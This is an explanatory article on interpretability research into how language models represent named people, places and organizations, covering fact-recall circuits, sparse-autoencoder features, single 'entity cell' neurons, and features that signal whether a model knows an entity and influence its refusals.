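# How Language Models Internally Represent Named People, Organizations and States

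## What happens inside a language model when it reads a name?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Much of its training text concerns particular people, companies, places and states, and a trained model can complete many sentences about them correctly. This knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, rather than in a separate database. When the model reads a name, it uses these weights to compute temporary internal values. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, record and alter these values to learn how the model responds to the name.

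Here, an *entity* is a named person, organization, place or state, and a *mention* is one occurrence in a text of a name or description that refers to it. "Barack Obama" and "Obama" can be two mentions of one entity.

### One prompt, layer by layer

Consider the prompt "The capital of France is". The model first cuts it into *tokens*, the words and pieces of words in which it reads and writes. These words are so common that each usually has a token of its own. For each token the model looks up a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers: 48 in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model of 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, and 32 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer is that token's *hidden state*. Each layer adds to it:

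h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here i is the token's position, l is the layer, a is the output of attention and m is the output of a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each layer adds its results to a running sum, so researchers also call the hidden state the *residual stream*.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several *attention heads*. A head assigns weights to the current token and those before it, forms a weighted sum of vectors computed from their states, and adds the result to the current token's state. Information never moves from a later token to an earlier one, so in "The capital of France is", the state on "France" can reflect "The capital of" but not "is".

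The MLP works on one token at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, describe a neuron as a pair of vectors. One detects a pattern in the incoming hidden state, and the match sets the neuron's activation; the layer then adds the other vector to the state in proportion to that activation. (They were looking for *entity cells*, single neurons that respond consistently to one entity and help retrieve facts about it.)

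After the last layer, the model converts the state on the final token, "is", into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should get the highest score. The state on "France" can contribute to that score only if attention moves information from "France" to "is".

### Joining the pieces of a name

"France" fits into one token, but most names do not. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) found in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* that 87% of the names in a standard collection of sentences with marked names took two or more tokens, with a median of three. "Eiffel tower" is split into "Eif", "fel" and "tower". Only the last token's state can draw on all the others, so most studies measure an entity's representation there, at the *last name token*.

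The model joins a name's tokens in its early layers, a process researchers call *detokenization*. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) used classifiers to predict the preceding tokens from the last token's state in Llama-2-7b. For both multi-token words and entities, information about the preceding tokens faded in the early layers, as if one unit had replaced the pieces. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that attention first writes a signal from the earlier pieces into the last token's state, and the MLP then combines this signal with the last token's own vector. That experiment split ordinary words artificially, so it doesn't show whether real multi-token names are joined the same way. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024),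 by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, studied the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and observed early attention heads in Google's Gemma 2 models merging each name into its last token.

The model's state at the last token of a name often holds less than the name's full spelling. Morand and colleagues fed this state back into a model, together with a trained vector that prompts it to write the name out. The best models reproduced about 65% of names exactly, and the failed attempts were typically close in meaning to the right name. Phi-2's rate rose from 64% to 93% when it could also copy from the original sentence. It reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences without context, so the state holds something particular to names.

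### How an attribute reaches the end of the prompt

The standard account of the next steps goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The paper's method, causal tracing, is a form of *activation patching*, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another to find which of them carry a given piece of information. In the first, clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, corrupted run, the experimenters add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model tends to stop giving that answer. In the third run, they repeat the corruption but restore a single hidden state to its clean value. If "Seattle" recovers, that state carried something the answer depends on.

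Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements, which lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a state that identifies the subject and output stored properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. As further evidence, they edited the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris.

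In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves through a model as it recalls a fact. They mostly used *ablation*, which means removing or suppressing a component to see what the model can no longer do. They tested GPT-2 and the six-billion-weight GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple". They describe recall in three steps.

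1. Early MLPs enrich the state on the last name token with many attributes. The experimenters projected the state for "Iron Man" onto the vocabulary and got "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark" among the top tokens. Across subjects, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut that share by about 88%; switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
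2. The relation ("is owned by") passes to the final token. Blocking attention from the final token to the words outside the name lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%.
3. In later layers, attention heads on the final token draw the attribute from the enriched name. Blocking attention to the name there lowered the probability by up to 60%.

In the last step, the attention heads do more than copy the most prominent attribute. The right answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the model's representation of the name, but first in the attention output that delivered it. Geva and colleagues found such an output in only 68.2% of prompts, so their account does not directly explain about a third of them.

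### What later experiments revised

Ferrando and colleagues found the same broad circuit in Gemma 2, with later attention heads moving attributes from the name to the final token. The order of events has held up fairly well, but the simpler parts of the explanation have not.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied the attention heads of Pythia-2.8b and found that the model recalls a fact by adding up several separate contributions, rather than by extracting only the attribute in question. For "Germany has capital city", some heads attend to the name and raise the scores of words connected with Germany, including "Rhine" and "BMW" as well as "Berlin". Others attend to the relation and raise capitals in general, including London and Canberra. Berlin gets the highest total because it belongs to both sets. Mixed heads do both jobs at once, and MLPs on the final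 token further raise the relation's typical answers. The heads that attend to the name work the same way whatever the question, so they also raise attributes the prompt didn't ask for. "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, still raises "basketball". A date in the prompt can also affect the answer by more than one route. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) identifies two in four open models, one through the last token of the name and one directly to the final position, and their contributions add up.

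The dominance of early MLPs may depend on the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. They found the early-MLP pattern again in GPT and Llama, but early attention mattered more in Alibaba's Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. A second test, which cuts out attention while keeping the rest of the state restored, did not confirm the finding about attention, but a third, which zeroes the outputs, did. Choe and colleagues attribute the second test's result to its design. They may be right, but the Qwen result is less settled than the GPT one.

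The largest revision is to the idea that a fact is stored in one place. Geva and colleagues had already cited a finding by Hase and colleagues (2023) that editing can change a fact at weights other than those where tracing locates it, which weakens the Space Needle edit as evidence of where a fact is stored. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, then looked for the smallest set of layers sufficient to recall a fact, using 2,000 prompts per model. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let chosen layers process Merkel's name normally and filled the skipped layers with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German" rather than "English", it did not need the skipped layers.

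On average, the name needed no further processing after layer 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B. The path to that point usually involved several layers, and 33% of the paths in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one. In more than 80% of cases, a second, longer path through deeper layers gave the same answer. The finished state was not always enough by itself. When Hochman and colleagues supplied it to all later layers but replaced everything earlier with the Gates version, Llama missed the answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. Later tokens evidently draw on the name's state at several depths, so a measurement at one layer can miss part of what the model represents about an entity.

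### Directions, probes and features

Patching and ablation work on whole states or components. To test whether a state encodes a particular property, researchers mostly look for a *direction*, a fixed vector in the space of hidden states such that how far a state extends along it tracks the property. In the classic example, the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) define a concept as linearly encoded if changing that concept alone always moves the representation vector in the same direction, whatever the other concepts are. They proved that training favours such encodings in a simplified model of next-token prediction with yes-or-no concepts. This makes it reasonable to look for directions, though any given property may not have one.

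A *linear probe* finds a direction from labelled examples. For example, one might record the model's internal state x at the last token of each of several hundred city names, label each city as European or not, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive only for the European ones. One then tests the formula on cities left out of the fitting. In Popovič and Färber (2026), *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, probes on attention-head outputs identified the right relation out of five, such as "child", in up to 91% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

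Probes need someone to choose the property beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. It responds to a difficulty called superposition, which *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes: models represent far more properties than they have neurons, and so spread each property over many of them. An SAE is a separate network trained to rewrite each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

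x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The state x is roughly a constant vector b plus a sum of dictionary directions d, each multiplied by its activation f. In the version that Ferrando and colleagues used, the SAE computes eⱼ·x + cⱼ, where eⱼ and cⱼ are learned. If the result exceeds a learned threshold, it becomes fⱼ; otherwise fⱼ is zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty for each nonzero activation. A *feature* (some papers say latent) is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation on each token. On "France", an SAE might activate one feature that also responds to other countries and another that responds to French cheese and French verbs, and leave nearly all others at zero. Anyone who looks only at features misses whatever part of x the sum leaves out.

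*Steering* tests a direction by replacing x with x + αd during a run, where α sets the strength, and observing how the output changes. For example, an experimenter could steer the state on "Germany" in "The capital of Germany is" along a direction that separates France from Germany, and check whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Berlin". Ablating a direction removes the state's component along it. If d has length 1, this means subtracting (x·d)d from x.

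### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains certain information, but it takes an intervention, such as patching, ablation or steering, to show that the model uses it. Almost every claim about how models represent entities depends on this distinction, which a toy model can illustrate.

Suppose hidden states have three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the model must complete "Spain is a country in" with "Europe" or "Asia". It computes the score 2h₁ + h₂ + 0·h₃ and answers "Europe" if the score is positive. The third number is 1 for monarchies and −1 for republics.

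| Country | Hidden state | Probe for monarchy (reads h₃) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain | (1, 1, 1) | monarchy | 3 |
| France | (1, 1, −1) | republic | 3 |
| Japan | (−1, −1, 1) | monarchy | −3 |
| India | (−1, −1, −1) | republic | −3 |

The probe is right every time, but changing Spain's third number to −1 leaves the score at 3 because the model multiplies that number by zero. Changing the first number to −1 lowers the score to −1, and the model places Spain in Asia. The same caution applies to real probes. Popovič and Färber state that breaking down their probe's decision by attention head explains the probe, not the model's computation.

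Interventions can mislead too. If we set Spain's first number to zero, the score falls only to 1 and the answer remains "Europe", because the second number still supports it. The model was nevertheless using the first number. Hochman and colleagues found that such backup paths are common, so an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that a component is unused. The result also applies only to the task tested, since a choice between "king" and "president" could well depend on h₃.

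An intervention can err in the other direction by producing behaviour that plays no part in ordinary runs. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models ever use the deeper backup paths without intervention. Steering often involves large changes to the hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the hidden state. Almost any vector might disturb the output at that strength, so they also steered with ten randomly chosen features at the same layer and strength for comparison.

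## Does a model have a separate feature or neuron for each entity?

A model could represent Barack Obama with a single unit that is active when a text concerns him and inactive otherwise. Or it could represent him with a combination of units that also serve other entities, such as one for US presidents, one for lawyers and one for people from Hawaii. The first scheme needs a unit for every entity, while the second needs far fewer, because twenty units, active three at a time, give 1,140 combinations.

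Neuroscientists have long debated the same question about the brain. They call a neuron reserved for one entity a *grandmother cell*, after an imagined neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the term began as a joke, and that the most famous candidate doesn't fit the idea well. The human neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

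The unit that represents an entity can be a neuron or an SAE feature, and the evidence differs for each. A model has a fixed number of neurons, but researchers choose how many features an SAE has, and one feature's direction can combine the outputs of many neurons. Finding a feature for Obama would therefore show that hidden states have a direction for him, but it would not show that he has his own neuron.

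### Entity features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known entity features come from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on hidden states from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states.

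The 4-million-feature dictionary had features for famous people, including Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln and Amelia Earhart. The largest dictionary had features for countries, including Rwanda, Belgium and Iceland. Many of these country features were also active on descriptions of the country, so they were not just detecting its name.

The researchers examined the feature for one landmark, the Golden Gate Bridge, in more detail. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Essentially all the strong activations were on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included activations on other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments. The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers gave the model the first sentence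 of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Korean, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language.

These tests mostly measure specificity, or whether the bridge is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring how reliably the feature activates when the bridge comes up. The Wikipedia sentences provide a basic check of this for passages mainly about the bridge.

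Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. The feature can therefore steer the output, but the model never reaches such values by itself, so an ablation gives better evidence about ordinary processing. For the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", they switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much the probability of "Sacramento" fell relative to that of "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, while the California and Los Angeles features had little. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some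 other prompts the same method found no interesting intermediate steps. Still, it shows an entity's own feature contributing to an answer together with features for related things.

Even an entity with its own feature activates many others. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were:

- the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge;
- one for the word "bridge" in several languages;
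- one for phrases containing "Golden Gate";
- one for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges;
- one for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

Only the first is specific to the bridge. At least for this landmark, Claude 3 Sonnet thus combined both schemes, using a dedicated direction along with many features that the bridge shares with other things.

### Feature splitting and missing features

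The number of entities with their own feature depends heavily on the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the 1-million-feature dictionary. The 4-million dictionary had two in its place, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven. These were more specific than the original feature and pointed in similar directions, a pattern called *feature splitting*. All three dictionaries describe the same hidden states, so the extra features come from dividing those states more finely, not from a change in the model.

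Splitting is possible because related things have similar directions. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, also in San Francisco, were close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist regions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. A small dictionary can cover a group of related things with one feature, and a larger one can split them between several features. Larger dictionaries also contain features with no counterpart in smaller ones, such as a group for earthquakes.

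To find out how complete the dictionaries were, the researchers took names from several families of concepts and followed the same procedure for each.

1. They gave Sonnet a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five most active features on the final token.
2. Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each of those features responds to.
3. A human rater judged whether any explanation specifically gave the concept as the most important part. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, while "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

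Larger dictionaries covered more entities, but coverage stayed incomplete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, yet only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature even in the 34-million-feature dictionary. The model therefore knew of boroughs that had no feature in the dictionary.

Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how often it occurs in the text. Templeton and colleagues measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 single-word names in each category. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of its working features. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never activated over 10 million tokens. With some 12 million working features, the threshold was a little under one mention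 per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a minor politician whose name occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion working features. (The SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, so the test can't separate the influence of the two.)

Better training leaves fewer features dead. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7% of them were dead. But they also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so entities are probably harder to cover in the models that represent the most of them.

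An SAE may lack a feature for an entity even when the model knows about it. The dictionary may be too small, as with the boroughs. Features that the entity shares with others may also be enough to identify it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be identified by combining a feature for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York state. The information could also be in the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or in a layer on which nobody trained an SAE. Anyone comparing entities by their features has to allow for this, because a famous state will have its own feature and an obscure one may not, even if the model handles both the same way.

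### Do the features correspond to neurons?

Templeton and colleagues tested whether SAE features, such as those for entities, simply copy the activity of single neurons. They compared a random sample of features from the 1-million dictionary with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. When they inspected the best matches, they found almost no resemblance in content between the feature and the neuron. Randomly selected neurons were also much harder to interpret than randomly selected features, and a typical neuron responded in several unrelated contexts.

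This counts against grandmother cells as the general rule in Claude 3 Sonnet. It doesn't rule out such cells for some well-known entities, because the sample covered features of every kind and a random draw of neurons would rarely include one.

### The search for entity cells

Yona and colleagues looked for neurons for individual entities in seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They chose 200 popular entities from PopQA, a collection of factual questions based on Wikidata, and searched for the best neuron for each. The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B.

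They began with prompts of the form "The role of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation a of every MLP neuron at the last name token. Some neurons have high activations on almost any text, so they standardized each one against 399 generic prompts:

z = (a − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over the generic prompts, and ε is a tiny constant (10⁻⁶) that prevents division by zero. They then gave each neuron a stability score:

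S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

This second formula uses the mean and standard deviation across prompts about one entity. A neuron scores high if it responds strongly and consistently, and the highest-scoring neuron in the model is the candidate entity cell.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5 of 28, although the search covered every layer. The two exceptions were for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also everyday words.

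The score can rank a weakly responding candidate neuron above a strongly responding one, because Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity and two values can be close by chance. For example, a neuron with z-values of 10 and 12 scores 121, while one with z-values of 3.0 and 3.1 scores about 186 because its values are closer together. The formula also doesn't measure whether a neuron responds to other entities, so a neuron that responded to every familiar name could score well too.

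Most of the candidate neurons seem more selective than that, since almost every entity on the full list has a different one. Three pairs share a neuron: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, so these neurons may respond to the word rather than to the entity. Not all the candidates can be responding only to the last word, because Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons.

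### Suppressing and activating a cell

To test whether the model uses a candidate neuron, the experimenters first multiplied the neuron's activation by a factor α, which they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. For Obama's candidate, neuron 10941 in layer 2, the score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123 at α = −3. The score for Donald Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 candidates passed this test, meaning that recall of the target fell substantially while the model kept working normally.

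Yona and colleagues describe this as evidence that the cells are necessary, which is somewhat too strong. Setting α = 0 would remove the neuron, but setting α = −3 multiplies its usual output by −3. This could push the hidden state away from Obama even if other neurons also identify him. So the test shows that the cell has a strong and specific influence on recall, but recall might still work without it.

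The second test ran in the other direction. The experimenters replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and filled in average values over many entities at that position. This tells the model that X is some entity without indicating which. They then set the candidate neuron to

m + α(v − m)

where m is its average activation over entities, v is its activation when the real name is present, and α is the strength of the injection. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the five most likely next tokens.

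With the real name in place, the model met this standard on only 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities. On those 109, activating the entity's own neuron recovered 63.3% of the answers. The average values alone recovered 1.8%, as did activating another entity's neuron, which rules out that any strong disturbance would have worked. Activating the five best neurons instead of a single one raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42 of 79.

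The 63.3% is probably optimistic. For each entity, the experimenters tried nine strengths between 1 and 200 and reported the best, and they acknowledge that a fixed strength would be a fairer test. They also checked only the first token, so a model can get credit for a word it merely associates with the entity. Still, the gap from 1.8% is too large to dismiss, and a single early neuron evidently can direct Qwen2.5-7B to facts about a particular entity.

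Yona and colleagues interpret the cells as access points. On their account, a cell writes an entity's identity into the hidden state, and later layers use that identity to retrieve what the model knows. The facts themselves need not be stored in the cell and can remain distributed over many components.

### Other spellings, names and languages

If a neuron represents an entity, it should respond to other ways of naming it. Yona and colleagues tested this by repeating the search with altered names. Most misspellings and alternative phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and the agency's full name shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. For these three entities, the neuron does not depend on a particular sequence of tokens. But three exceptionally well-known examples can't establish how common this is among the 200 entities.

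### Limits of the entity-cell result

The sample of 200 entities is narrow, with 82 locations, 48 people, 64 other entities (mostly films and other works) and only 6 organizations. Three of the six are bands, and the others are the European Union, the White House and Atlético de Madrid. There are no companies, so the results don't cover firms such as Siemens. In the suppression test, 68% of locations and 54% of people passed. The European Union, Japan and India passed, while China, Italy and the Netherlands did not, so some of the most prominent states lack a reliable cell. Coverage was higher for more popular entities, and all 200 were already popular.

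The larger problem is that the causal results weaken considerably in other models.

| Model | Candidates passing suppression, out of 200 | Of those, entities passing injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

The injection column counts entities under a stricter criterion than the 63.3% figure, which compares the answer's probability with its probability when the real name is present. In OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, about as large a share of entities passed as in Qwen2.5-7B, but suppressing a neuron also affected the control entity, so it is hard to call the effect specific to one entity. In the four models outside the Qwen family, altered names led to exactly the same neuron in only 30% to 50% of attempts, and the candidate neurons were generally deeper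 in the model and spread over more layers.

The pattern is more consistent within the Qwen family. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained further to follow instructions had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its cells passed the suppression test. The newer Qwen3-8B also had its candidates in early layers, but their causal effects were weaker. Yona and colleagues suggest that the composition of Qwen's training data might explain the difference between families, but they did not test this. As of October 2026, there appears to be no independent replication or published reply, so for now strong entity cells are best regarded as a property of Qwen2.5-7B that other models partly share.

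### Between one neuron and the whole state

A model could also represent an entity with a small group of neurons, which a search for the single best neuron can miss. Studies of other kinds of content show that groups of very different sizes can matter.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons, spread over several layers, that controls when a model writes "an". Removing the six greatly changed the model's predictions. Removing the rest of the MLP computation in those layers, except for four neurons that are always active, left the predictions nearly intact. The search found no such group for many other prompts, either because the computation involves too many neurons or because the search missed them.

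At the other extreme, *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) reports sets of 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model's total, for abstract patterns such as a tipping point. Silencing one of these sets left the model unable to name the pattern in a text, but it still named the topic correctly. Silencing the same number of random neurons did not have this effect. Very few neurons in these sets served only one pattern or topic, so a concept can be separable from others even when nearly all of its neurons also serve other concepts.

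Nobody has yet run either kind of search for named entities, but there is evidence that an entity can be recovered without identifying any unit for it. Morand and colleagues decoded names from complete hidden states. Their method decoded the state on "Lights" in "The City of Lights" as "City of Lights" at layer 6 and "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11. Even when an entity has no reliable neuron and no feature in the available dictionary, researchers can still measure the whole state at the last token of its name.

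## How does a model register whether it knows an entity?

A language model can write as fluently about a person who doesn't exist as about a famous one. If someone asks a chat model about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, it may reply that it has no information, or it may make up a birthplace for him. Which it does depends partly on a signal that the model computes as it reads the name. This signal marks the name as one about which the model can recall facts. Unlike an entity cell, it doesn't identify which entity it is, so it can be the same for LeBron James and San Francisco.

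### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues looked for this signal in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and prompted each model for their attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the entities in between.

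The researchers acknowledge that these labels are rough. A model can guess some attributes of an entity it has never encountered. It can also know an entity but not the attributes tested. For cities, the test covered country, population, elevation and coordinates, so a model that placed a city in the right country but got every figure wrong would not count as knowing it.

The next step was to find SAE features that respond to one group and not the other. For every feature, the researchers computed the share of known entities that activate it at the last name token, and the same share for unknown entities. The difference is the feature's *separation score*:

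s(known) = f(known) − f(unknown)

s(unknown) = f(unknown) − f(known)

To find a feature that detects known entities, Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature on players, films, cities and songs. The score was the share of known entities on which the feature was active minus the share of unknown ones. They selected the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest, and excluded features that were active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text. For example, a feature active on 180 of 200 known players (0.90) and 30 of 300 unknown ones (0.10) would score 0.80 on players. If it scored 0.75 on films, 0.70 on cities and 0.40 on songs, its lowest score would be 0.40, so it would rank above a feature that scored 0.95 on players but 0.10 on songs.

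In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The lowest scores across types also rose towards the middle layers, so features in the early layers were weaker and more specific to one type of entity. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. This fits with a model having to join the pieces of a name before it can recognize the whole.

The selected features distinguished some very similar names. In Gemma 2 2B, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine" activated the known-entity feature, while "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the unknown-entity feature. The false titles use ordinary words in a familiar pattern, so the features can't be responding only to strange spellings.

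The researchers chose these features because they generalized across the four entity types, so some of that generality is guaranteed. A fairer test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| the known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |

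The difference has the expected sign in all three models, but the unknown-entity feature missed nearly half the songs in both Gemma models, possibly because some titles appeared in the training data in other contexts. The absence of the unknown signal on a single name is therefore weak evidence that the model knows it.

The main tests included no politicians, firms or states. Ferrando and colleagues also give example sentences, generated by a language model, about companies such as Walmart and Sony and scientists such as Isaac Newton. They take these examples as a sign that the features are highly general, but report no activation rates. None of the examples are about states. States would be hard to test this way because a model can probably recall two facts about nearly all of them.

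### What the signal does

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. They then used these features to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which had learned through further training to decline some questions by saying it lacks information.

The researchers asked the model 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. The unmodified model declined to answer some of them, and it declined almost all of them when steered along the unknown-entity feature. Steering also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. When the researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write along this feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. This result is better evidence than the steering about how the model works when it runs normally.

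Steering towards "known" had a smaller effect, reducing refusals only slightly overall, although it did turn a refusal about Wilson Brown into an invented answer. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, it did not reduce refusals at all, while steering towards "unknown" increased them, as in Gemma.

The effect of steering also depends on its strength. Without steering, the chat model gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it does not know. At strengths from 200 to 400, it declined to answer. At 500, it began to describe him wrongly as a professional soccer player, and at the highest strengths its output started to break down. The main experiments used strengths between 400 and 550, which includes the strength at which this error appeared.

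Features from the base model control refusal in the chat model, even though the base model was not trained to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reused an existing recognition mechanism. However, chat training did not make the model good at reporting what it recognizes. When they asked "Are you sure you know the player …?", Gemma 2 2B favored "yes" even for unknown players, and steering changed this answer only slightly.

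The unknown signal also interferes with recall by weakening the attention heads that carry attributes from the name to the final token, so less of what the model stores about the name reaches the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, one such head in layer 20 raises "NBA", "basketball" and "Clippers" for the player Kawhi Leonard. How much a head attends to the name depends on a vector computed from the name's state, called a *key*, so steering that state changes the key. In the experiment, steering with the unknown-entity feature lowered attention to known names, and steering with the known-entity feature raised attention to unknown ones.

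The researchers compared these changes with the effects of ten random features. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten, and the unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more than nine. The result was less consistent in Gemma 2 9B, where the best unknown-entity feature outperformed only one random feature, although the second-best outperformed nine. The attention experiments used sentences for the model to complete, while the refusal experiments used questions to the chat model, so together they don't establish that weaker attention causes refusals.

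It is also unclear how much recognition depends on a few shared features. An unreviewed forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, identified 106 features that were active for Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for invented names. Switching them off lowered the probability of "basketball" for Jordan by only 1.8%. Switching off 535 random features lowered it by 7%, but the sets differ too much in size for a fair comparison. The test also measured recall of one fact, which the model might still manage even if it no longer marked Jordan as familiar.

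### Whether declining is the default

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, suggests that this model declines questions by default unless it recognizes a name, rather than an unfamiliar name triggering the refusal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's MLPs with a network of 30 million more interpretable features. They traced how these features influence one another on a given prompt, then checked the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

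*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a circuit in which features that lead to a refusal are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. A review of the paper gives the example of "Michael Jordan", which activates the known-entity features, so the model answers. On this account, some invented answers arise when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. The review's example is Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal.

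Lindsey and colleagues present their circuits as proof that a mechanism operates in certain cases, not as an estimate of how often it does. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

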